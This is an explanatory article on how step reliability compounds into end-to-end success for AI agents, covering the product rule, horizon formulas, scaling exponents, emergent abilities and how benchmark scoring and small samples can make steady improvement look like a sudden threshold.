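# Compounding step errors and apparent competence thresholds in AI agents

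## What a competence threshold for AI agents would be

A competence threshold is a level of model ability below which AI agents almost always fail at a task and above which they usually succeed. The idea comes up because many of the tasks people give agents involve a long series of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If the chance of finishing is roughly the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps, a modest gain in per-step reliability could turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. There are other explanations, some of which attribute the threshold to the test rather than the agent.

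### The agent loop

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps a second program around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and uses "agentic language model" to mean the model plus its harness. The harness gives the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or time runs out.

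*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the usual form of this loop, a cycle of thought, action and observation, to a 2023 method named ReAct. The harness can be tiny. SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing real faults in open-source software, compares language models in a loop that gives them only a command line. The main part of that program has fewer than 100 lines of code (SWE-bench, 2025).

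Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong date for any event that runs past midnight, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent (1) lists the project's files, (2) searches them for the function that computes dates, (3) opens the file containing it, (4) writes a short script that reproduces the bug and (5) runs the script. The output points to another file, which handles time zones, so the agent (6) opens that file, (7) edits one line, (8) reruns the script, (9) runs the project's tests and (10) reports that the job is done.

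Each of those ten is a step, meaning one action or decision. Step reliability is the probability that the agent gets one step right, and end-to-end success is the probability that the whole task comes out correct. An evaluator can estimate end-to-end success by running the agent many times and counting how often it fixes the bug. If the edit at step seven breaks every other date in the calendar, the task fails even if the other nine steps are right. Other mistakes do less harm. An agent that opens the wrong file at step three loses a turn but can look again. Recovery means noticing and repairing an error before it ruins the task, and it makes end-to-end success much harder to calculate from step reliability.

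Ten steps is realistic for an easy job. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for command-line work that averaged 10.2 steps on the tasks that it and a rival model both solved. Tasks in harder benchmarks are much longer. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of about 260 model calls per task.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, which makes length a property of the task rather than the agent. But benchmarks usually report the number of turns a model took, and *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that this mostly reflects the model's habits. On one set of command-line tasks, Gemini took a median of eight turns, while agents given a stated limit on turns finished the median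 task in one, by issuing every command at once without reading any output.

### Strong and weak models in the same loop

When models of different ability run in the same loop on long tasks, the weaker ones tend to score near zero while the stronger ones finish many. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed this early on. It tested 27 models on simulated household chores, such as putting a pan on a dining table, and estimated about 35 turns per chore. GPT-4 completed 39 of 50 chores, GPT-3.5 completed eight and Llama-2-70B completed one. Nine models completed none. On a simulated web shop, where a purchase took about five turns, GPT-3.5 slightly outscored GPT-4 (64.1 against 61.1), so task length probably contributed to the gap on the chores. The comparison is loose, because the shop awarded a graded reward and the chores were pass or fail.

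Newer models show the same spread. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests 67 models in one harness on 89 command-line jobs, from training a text classifier to administering a system. In June 2026 the two weakest, Llama 4 Maverick and Command A, each scored 2.25%, or two of the 89 jobs. GPT-5.5 scored 73.20%. By October, the best model had reached 87.64% on the revised jobs in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

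General skill at hard problems does not explain the gap. Cheng and colleagues tested models on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 93.3% on the AIME and 3.4% on Terminal-Bench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% and 68.5%.

None of this yet establishes a threshold. The scores of the 67 models Vals AI tested decline almost continuously, with no gap between neighbours in the ranking larger than seven percentage points. Thresholds could still exist, because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and averaging over tasks with different thresholds would make the change in scores look gradual. The ranking also doesn't compare scores with a separate measure of ability, so it can't show whether success rises gradually or suddenly as ability increases. A proper test would hold the task and the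 harness fixed and order the models by some independent measure of ability.

Holding the harness fixed matters because any competence threshold would apply to a model and its harness together. In Vals AI's October results, GPT-5.5 scored 76.40% in the benchmark's usual harness and 57.30% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

### Two patterns that people confuse

A model's success rate falls as its tasks get longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite the best-known measurement, made by the evaluation group METR in 2025. Frontier models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take a skilled person less than about four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Human time is used here as a proxy for the number of steps. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports a steeper fall. In one simulated business environment, Gemini completed 96.7% of tasks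 at the smallest workload and none at the largest, which was about sixteen times bigger.

A task has a competence threshold if, over a narrow range of model ability, success on it rises from almost never to most of the time. A curve of success against task length cannot show a threshold, however steep it is. Every model's success rate might fall as tasks get longer even if, at any given length, success rates are spread evenly from low to high across models.

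The two patterns are easy to confuse because the same multiplication could produce both, and because they interact. Lengthening the task should raise the threshold. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 57.30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Vals AI's June results. A month later it solved none of the 46 much longer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where the leader, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3%. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, so this comparison is only suggestive. Asking whether a model has passed "the" threshold for agents therefore makes little sense without naming the task.

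There is also no single scale of ability. At the largest workload in *SkillHorizon*, Grok completed 83.3% of the tasks in a logistics environment and the other four models completed none, which looks very much like a threshold that only Grok had passed. At the same workload in the factory environment, all five models scored zero.

### Emergent abilities

The argument about agents draws on an older one about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It measured size mainly by the amount of computation used in training.

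One feature of a competence threshold is sharpness, meaning that performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher.

The other is unpredictability, meaning nobody could have foreseen the jump by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

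A threshold could be sharp and still predictable if someone can measure how reliably weaker agents complete single steps and work out from that when agents will start to complete the whole task. Such a threshold would be much less alarming than an ability that appears without warning.

The term needs two adjustments when applied to agents. An agent that acts at random will almost never fix a bug, so the floor is practically zero, compared with 50% for guessing on a two-way question. Release date or a general ability score must also often replace training computation as the horizontal axis, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used.

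Limits on training compute would keep agents from working only if the competence threshold stayed at a fixed amount of compute. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data can lower it. Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scores 2.2%. The training data cost about $1,000 to generate, though a far larger model supplied the example runs.

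### Three candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that many small errors multiply. Huang and colleagues built long command-line tasks out of segments, usually six, and stopped each run at the first segment it failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74% of the time. Over six segments, the success rates were 47% and 16%. The example shows how a moderate gap grows into a large one, but it does not test whether errors behave this way. Huang and colleagues computed the typical rate as a geometric mean of the rates at which runs passed each segment they reached, so raising it to the sixth power reproduces the overall result more or less by construction. A test would measure step reliability separately, on short tasks, and check whether it predicts success on long ones.

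Alternatively, weak agents may lack a component skill that the task requires. An agent that cannot write a valid command will fail a ten-step task as surely as a hundred-step one, and averaging its other abilities will not show why. *AgentBoard* (2024), an early benchmark, reports that "emergent agentic abilities" depend strongly on basic ones: connecting words to the things in an environment, modelling how that environment behaves, and reflecting on one's own mistakes. In AgentBench, 64.1% of the household runs ended because the model chose an action that the environment did not offer. This could reflect a missing skill, but occasional errors could also explain it. If one invalid action is enough to end a run, a model that chose one on just 3% of its turns would lose about the same share of 35-turn runs.

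A better case comes from Cheng and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B. They also set the mathematics problems as terminal tasks, so the model can evidently operate in an agent loop. Yet on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, it scored 0.0% on the first attempt, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 50.0%. Writing a query usually takes only a few steps, so small compounding errors can't easily explain the gap.

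The remaining candidate is the way evaluators score the work. Vals AI gives a model no credit for a job unless it passes every test. Under this kind of scoring, an agent that goes from completing a fifth of a job to completing four fifths shows no improvement, then appears to leap when it completes the rest. Critics have argued on similar grounds that many emergent abilities are a mirage. When Li and colleagues scored 15 models on 30 of their tasks, the average was 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit.

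Scoring and multiplication overlap, since errors only multiply into failure when success requires every part to be right. The difference is whether that requirement comes from the job itself or from how the test is scored. In the finance environment of *SkillHorizon*, the share of local goals that GPT completed fell from 93.7% to 85.8% as the workload grew, while its rate of fully acceptable tasks fell from 66.7% to zero. The share of local goals may better describe what the agent can do if it is drafting a report that someone will check anyway, but the rate of fully acceptable tasks is the better measure for a payroll, where every part has to be right.

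## How step reliability multiplies into end-to-end success

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting the first two steps right is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.0%. A third step multiplies that by 0.99 again, which gives 97.0%. If p is the step reliability and n is the number of steps, the chance of getting every step right is

success = pⁿ

At 99% per step, the ten-step calendar repair would come out right 90.4% of the time, and a hundred-step task 36.6% of the time.

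This is the product rule of probability. It gives the end-to-end success of an agent under four assumptions:

1. Every step is necessary.
2. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.
3. Step reliability is constant from the first step to the last.
4. The agent never repairs an error.

Real agents break all four to some degree. An agent that opens the wrong file and then looks again breaks the fourth, for example. The formula is still a useful baseline, and people who build agents start from it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an analysis of a business agent in production, uses it to show that 95% reliability per step gives only about 60% over ten steps. Longer tasks are much less forgiving:

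| Step reliability | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Over 50 steps, an agent with 95% step reliability fails more than nine times in ten, and an agent with 99.9% fails about one time in twenty. Whether the second agent's 95.1% success rate is good enough depends on the job. Over 100 steps, its success rate falls to 90.5%, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business agents more reliable, calls unacceptable for companies that process millions of transactions a year.

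In the table, an agent with 99% step reliability succeeds about as often on 100 steps as one with 99.9% does on 1,000. This is because success depends almost entirely on the average number of errors per run, which is the step error rate ε (one minus p) multiplied by the number of steps n. When ε is small, pⁿ is very close to e^(−εn), where e is about 2.718. An average of one error per run means about 37% success, and one error in every ten runs means about 90%.

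### When errors are linked

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin toss to show why independence matters. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplying their success rates gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. But the true chance is one half if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

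Agents' errors often have a common cause. *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for automating workflows such as those in clinics, gives the examples of an outage in a service that several steps rely on and a clinic that lacks the right authorisation. If average step reliability stays the same, shared causes make end-to-end success higher than the product pⁿ, because they concentrate the errors in fewer runs. If an agent makes no errors in half of its runs and gets 98% of steps right in the other half, its average step reliability is 99%. Over 50 steps, pⁿ predicts 60.5% success, but the true figure is 68.2%. Over 500 steps, it predicts 0.7%, but the true figure is 50% because the faultless runs still succeed.

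Even when steps are not independent, the chance that they all succeed is the chance that step one succeeds, times the chance that step two succeeds given that step one did, times the chance that step three succeeds given that the first two did, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) uses it to derive a guarantee for chains whose steps depend on one another.

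The chain rule also implies that an evaluator should measure step reliability only in runs that have had no errors so far. The share of all steps that an agent gets right includes steps taken after an error. If one mistake tends to bring on others, that share will be too low, and multiplying it across steps will underestimate the agent's end-to-end success. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were linked in the recorded runs of four models, on tasks of up to 50 steps.

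### The horizon formula

People often want to run the calculation backwards and ask how long a task an agent can handle at a given success rate. If s is the success rate required, setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The longest task is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states this as a formal proposition. It assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects its own errors. These assumptions are only for illustration, since the paper's experiments show that step reliability is not constant.

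When s is one half, H is the 50% horizon. An agent with 99% step reliability has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has a horizon of 693. For reliabilities this high, ln(p) is almost exactly −ε, so the 50% horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. For example, raising step reliability from 99% to 99.5% increases the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

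Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. The agent with 99.9% step reliability finishes 693 steps half the time, but its 80% horizon is 223 steps and its 99% horizon is only ten. For any value of p, the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon, so an evaluator can easily test the formula by measuring two horizons for the same agent and checking their ratio.

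### Unequal steps and Lusser's law

Steps differ in difficulty. In the calendar repair, an agent will almost always list the project's files correctly, but it is more likely to edit the wrong line or make the wrong change. When reliability varies by step, the probability of end-to-end success is the product of the individual reliabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Under Lusser's product law, a machine that works only when all its components work has a reliability equal to the product of theirs. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the law to Germany's V-1 flying bomb. The first ten reportedly all failed, blowing up on the launch pad or coming down in the English Channel, even though the builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. They called in Robert Lusser, who derived the law. In the United States, Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*,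 warned aeronautical engineers that a missile made of many good parts can still be unreliable. A missile with 300 essential components, each 99% reliable, would work about 5% of the time.

One unreliable step can reduce end-to-end success more than many reliable steps combined. If 49 steps of a 50-step task are each 99.9% reliable and the other is 60% reliable, the task succeeds with probability 0.999⁴⁹ × 0.6, or about 57%. Making the 49 reliable steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, while improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 86%.

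The average reliability of those 50 steps is 99.1%, and raising that to the 50th power gives 64%, which is too high. Using the average overestimates end-to-end success whenever the steps differ in reliability, because the product for a given average is largest when all the steps are equal. Raising the geometric mean, here 98.9%, to the 50th power gives the correct success rate.

### What counts as one step

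The number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the task. Carhart gives the example of a missile that should fail no more than 5% of the time. If engineers treat it as five components, such as the motor and the warhead, each can fail about 1% of the time, but if they divide it into 50 smaller parts, each can fail only 0.1% of the time.

Dividing a task into fewer, larger steps doesn't change the product, as long as the reliabilities are for those larger steps. Suppose the calendar repair has ten steps and each is 99% reliable, which multiplies to 90.4%. An evaluator could instead pair the steps and count five, so that searching for a function and opening its file become one step. Each pair is then 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, reliable, and five pairs also multiply to 90.4%.

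A figure such as "99% per step" means little without a definition of a step, and the same definition must be used to count the steps. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and gets 99% of the calls right. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. Applying the 99% to its 10,000 tokens instead would give a success rate of practically zero.

Agent tasks have no obvious unit for counting steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that "no single step count defines a long task", since turns, tool calls, tokens and elapsed time can all give different measures of its length. They add that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Using 80 as the step count in the formula would be a mistake, because it would treat retries as additional chances to fail when they are how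 the agent recovers. At 99% reliability, predicted success would fall from 82% to 45%.

How a developer splits up an agent's work can still affect how well it does, because the invariance covers only how steps are counted after a run, such as in pairs. Asking the model to do two operations in one turn changes what it does, and Sinha and colleagues found that regrouping the work this way altered accuracy, with no pattern that held across model families.

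### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula in AI is Yann LeCun's argument against autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, made the argument in a debate in March 2023 and in later lectures. In his MIT lecture that July, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), he let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wanted a redesigned system that plans by searching for actions that meet an objective. He used the same slide in a Harvard lecture of the same title in March 2024.

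Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the per-token error rate e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. But he thinks the argument's assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from them are open to challenge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that a program wrapped around the model could check for an error, backtrack and try something else, so the compounding argument identifies a weakness in how a model carries out a plan.

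LeCun's definition of e allows for some self-correction because it counts only unrecoverable errors. If a model writes a wrong sum and corrects it two lines later, and the finished answer counts as correct, then the wrong sum never took the answer outside the set of correct ones. This means nobody can estimate e by counting a model's visible mistakes, and the slides give no value for it. The popular figure of 1% is only an illustration. If e is constant, an agent that completes a 10,000-token task half the time must have an e of about 0.007%. Any fixed error rate, however low, eventually brings success close to zero, but this might happen only on tasks far longer than any that people care about.

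In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead dispute the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They argue that only a small share of tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, carry a serious risk of error. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest follow almost automatically from the context. Their formula therefore uses two error rates, one for the k key tokens and a much lower one for the other n − k.

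Concentrating the risk in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be correct. Suppose 100 tokens have an average error rate of 1%, but all the risk falls on nine of them. Each of the nine then fails 11% of the time, and the whole text is right 34.6% of the time, slightly less than the 36.6% when the risk is spread equally. Long answers would avoid exponential decay if the number of key tokens, k, grew more slowly than the total number, n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does. Their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key, but if that share holds at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured k and both error rates together on a single benchmark.

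### The optimistic reading

Sinha and colleagues start from much the same assumptions as LeCun but draw the encouraging conclusion that if small error rates ruin long tasks, small reductions in them make much longer tasks possible. Raising step reliability from 90% to 91% lengthens the 50% horizon by less than one step, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps. When reliability is close to 100%, the number of steps gained from a small fixed improvement is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate quadruples the gain.

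METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models on software tasks, measured by the time a skilled human takes, had been doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues treated the horizon as a number of steps and calculated the step reliability needed to produce a trend like that. Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires raising step reliability from 50% to 70.7%, but doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires a rise only from 98.9% to 99.5%. Someone who looked only at single-step tests would think progress had nearly stopped, even though the length of task the agent could finish was growing as fast as before.

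I would not read this as showing that long tasks are about to become easy.

A gain that is small in percentage points can be very hard to achieve. Going from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine of every ten errors, and the formula doesn't measure how much work that takes. Carhart's history of the V-2 rocket, which had about 30,000 different parts, illustrates the difficulty. Two of the first 18 rockets worked, and by the end of the war 75% to 80% did. If every part had been essential and equally reliable, the failure rate per part would have fallen from about seven in 100,000 to one in 100,000, an improvement of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The Germans made some 62,000 changes to the rocket during its production.

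## Why steady improvement can look like a sudden threshold

Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on what the chart's horizontal axis measures. When it measures step reliability, the success rate on a long task rises almost vertically. On a ten-step task, success climbs from 10% to 90% as step reliability goes from 79.4% to 99.0%, a range of 19.5 percentage points. On a 100-step task, the same climb happens between 97.7% and 99.9%, a range of 2.2 points, and at 1,000 steps the range is only 0.22 points.

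But developers can't directly set how reliable each step is. They train bigger models on more data with more computation, and people who ask whether agents will suddenly start to work usually want to know what happens as that continues. Task success that rises sharply with step reliability can rise gradually with scale, meaning the size of a model or the computation used to train it. Making the task longer doesn't make the rise with scale any steeper.

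### Success against scale

A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall as a power law: every tenfold increase in scale divides the reducible part of it by the same factor. Suppose step errors behave the same way, so that

−ln(p) = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the scale, a reflects how error-prone the steps are, and the exponent α sets how quickly errors fall as scale grows. For a reliable agent, −ln(p) is close to the step error rate. Halving it takes twice the scale if α is 1 and four times the scale if α is 0.5.

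Since success over n steps is pⁿ,

success = e^(−n × a × C^(−α))

For success to be 10%, the quantity n × a × C^(−α) has to equal −ln(0.1), which is 2.303. For 90% it has to equal −ln(0.9), which is 0.105. The larger number is 21.9 times the smaller. Dividing one condition by the other cancels both n and a, which leaves

(scale at 90% ÷ scale at 10%)^α = 21.9

So the scale must grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/α) for a task of any length, which is about 22-fold if α is 1 and 480-fold if α is 0.5. The table uses an α of 1 and sets the scale to 1 for a model that succeeds 10% of the time on the ten-step task.

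| Steps | Reliability for 10% success | Reliability for 90% success | Scale for 10% success | Scale for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 99.0% | 1 | 22 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 10 | 219 |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.99% | 100 | 2,185 |

Making the task ten times longer shifts the curve to the right by a factor of ten (or 100, if α is 0.5) without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. This is consistent with the cliff in the first chart. The agent has to eliminate about 95% of its errors to go from 79.4% to 99.0%, and about the same share to go from 97.7% to 99.9%, although the second increase looks much smaller.

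A 22-fold increase would look sudden on a chart covering eight orders of magnitude of computation, but it looks slower when measured in time. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found, then under the formula the step error rate halves every seven months, and a 21.9-fold fall takes 31 months. Agents would take that long to go from failing a task nine times in ten to completing it nine times in ten.

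Success also rises more abruptly at the bottom of the curve than at the top. Going from 0.1% to 10% requires only a threefold fall in −ln(p), which takes 11 months at METR's pace. Going from 90% to 99% requires a tenfold fall, which takes about two years. Progress before the climb is almost invisible, because a model whose −ln(p) is ten times that of the 10% model would succeed once in ten billion attempts. An agent can therefore go from almost always failing to being occasionally useful quite quickly, and still be far from dependable.

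### What the exponent might be

The width of the climb depends entirely on α, which nobody seems to have measured well for the steps of agent tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closest. Across six open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, step reliability rose with the logarithm of size, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation.

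One of Mittal's tasks comes close to the proper test of a threshold, because it holds the task and the agent loop fixed while the model changes. The agent follows a hidden chain of links and must call a tool to reveal each one. On chains of eight links, the two models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters succeeded in 10% of runs, and the two with 70 billion to 72 billion succeeded in 77%. If parameters are the measure of scale, that implies an α close to 1. But DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, succeeded in only 67%, so the next ninefold increase in size brought no improvement. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, which makes the comparison less clear. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per model at each length, far too few to fit an exponent.

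Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept a running sum correct for many more turns than smaller ones. They declined to derive a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

Better measurements exist for whole answers, and they are relevant because −ln(success) equals n times −ln(p) under the formula, so a whole task has the same exponent as its steps. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this kind of power law to their accuracy on 12 benchmarks. A fit to only the models with smaller training budgets predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the budget to within about two percentage points on average.

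Their exponents are small, ranging from about 0.13 on a set of factual questions to 0.37 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. (The paper's table of coefficients appears to print e^(−α) under the heading "A" and the logarithm of A under "alpha", so these figures are converted from the printed values.) With an α of 0.37, going from 10% to 90% takes roughly 4,000 times the computation. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the exponent is about 0.18 and the factor is over 40 million.

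The exponent also depends on how developers train the models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar law to the Pythia models, an older open family, over five orders of magnitude of computation. With one attempt per problem, they found an exponent of about 0.12 on GSM8K. Their formula has an extra term for errors that scale never removes, and its fitted value of about 2 would cap success at roughly 14%. Agents on such a curve would never cross a threshold. But the law Krajewski and colleagues fitted on the same test gives about 60% for their largest training budget. The training data Krajewski and colleagues used included a good deal of mathematics, so the cap probably reflects Pythia more than a general limit of language models.

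All these exponents come from averages over easy and hard questions, and averaging flattens the curve, so a single task could well have a larger exponent. Averaging the logarithms of the success rates instead preserves the power law if every problem has the same exponent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did this for a subset of HumanEval and correctly predicted GPT-4's result from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. This is good evidence for a power law, at least for short programs. The exponents of 1 and 0.5 used here for agents' steps are only illustrative, and smaller ones would make the rise in success more gradual.

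### How a test can create a false floor

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right on tasks of 50 steps. Its true success rate is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. An evaluator who gives it 100 such tasks will see no successes about 60% of the time.

An earlier version of the agent that got only 80% of its steps right would have had a true success rate of 0.0014%. The newer version is about 360 times more likely to finish a task, yet the most probable score for both is zero. A later version that gets 95% of its steps right will solve seven or eight of the 100 tasks. In the scores, progress seems to begin with that later version, after a long period without any.

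An agent that scores zero out of 100 could therefore still have a true success rate of up to 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 50 steps, that would allow a step reliability of up to 93%. Kimi K2.6 scored zero on 46 long command-line tasks, so its true success rate could be as high as about 6%, if the tasks were equally hard. An evaluator would need about 580 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from the agent with 90% step reliability.

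Testing too few models can also make steady improvement look like a jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applies the same formula to tokens. Its authors could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. If α is 1, the climb from 10% to 90% takes only a 22-fold increase in parameters, so all of it could fall between those two models. A plot of the results would then show three failures followed by a success.

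More attempts can show whether a model's success rate is really zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small models answer each question until one answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that included Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji. Other researchers had cited this task as an example of an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues found success rates of around one in 100,000 among the small models, and those rates rose steadily with size, much as the power law predicts. Even their largest model named the right film in only 0.26% of attempts, which an ordinary test would probably have recorded as zero.

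The method needs a task that random guessing almost never solves, which suits agents well, but the number of model calls it requires makes it hard to use on them. On a benchmark whose tasks average 260 model calls, 100,000 runs of a single task would take 26 million calls. Evaluators can use fewer calls by shortening the task until the weak agents sometimes succeed, then calculating the success rate this implies for the full-length task. That estimate depends on the assumption that errors multiply in the same way over the longer run.

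### Mixed tasks flatten the curve

If all the tasks in a test are about the same length and difficulty, agents will start to pass them at about the same scale, and the average score will rise as steeply as the curve for a single task. Including tasks of different lengths makes the rise more gradual.

Take a test with equal numbers of 10-step, 100-step and 1,000-step tasks. Every row of this table cuts −ln(p) tenfold.

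| −ln(p) | Success on 100-step tasks alone | Average over the mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 42% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 96% |

On the 100-step tasks alone, the agent's success rate rises from almost zero to 90% in two rows. The mixed average rises by about 30 points a row and then levels off. Raising the mixed average from 10% to 90% requires −ln(p) to fall about 390-fold, compared with 21.9-fold for the 100-step tasks alone. To achieve that, scale has to grow about 390-fold if α is 1, and about 150,000-fold if α is 0.5.

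Real agent benchmarks mix tasks of different lengths, difficulties and types, so their curves should be wide. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted an S-shaped curve to models' AgentBoard scores against their training computation, converted into a common unit. If the curve's slope is taken literally, rising from 10% to 90% of the fitted range takes about 30,000 times as much computation. Like the smooth ranking on Terminal-Bench, this average could still hide thresholds on individual tasks.

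Hu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with HumanEval, where one problem became much easier as models grew while another stayed almost impossible. So they fitted a separate curve to each problem and added the curves up, using the models' loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest problems. This method predicted that the largest model in one series would pass 5.987% of the time, while a single curve for the whole benchmark predicted 6.55%. The actual figure was 5.990%. Fitting problems separately improved the prediction in three of their four comparisons and made it worse in the fourth, Emoji Movie.

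### When steps improve at different speeds

So far we have assumed that every step has the same exponent. In practice, an agent might quickly stop writing invalid commands with scale but improve much less at judging which file to edit.

Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time, and half of its −ln(success) comes from steps with an α of 1 and half from steps with an α of 0.5. Reaching 90% success then takes about 140 times the scale, compared with 22 times if every step had an α of 1 and 480 times if every step had an α of 0.5. The steps with the higher α improve faster, so by the time the agent reaches 90%, the others account for 92% of the remaining −ln(success) and slow further progress.

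Hu and colleagues prove the general result that if the success rate of each step follows the power law, combining steps with different exponents always gives a curve that slows down relative to that law. This counts against the idea that multiplication alone makes abilities arrive faster than scaling laws predict. Multiplication shifts the rise in success to a larger scale and makes it no narrower.

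Yet some curves do speed up. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model sees four examples of an odd pattern and has to apply it to a new input. On five of them, success rose faster and faster relative to the power law. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few points to judge. They suggest that a large model contains several internal routes to an answer, and that a route which is useless in small models but improves quickly with scale eventually takes over. A curve with two routes fits their data better than the plain power law, but it also has more parameters, each task had only 20 questions, and they call their check of the idea superficial. Still, the results mean that a real threshold can be narrower than 21.9^(1/α), because agents will cross it sooner if step errors fall faster than a power law.

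### Do growing horizons follow from a power law?

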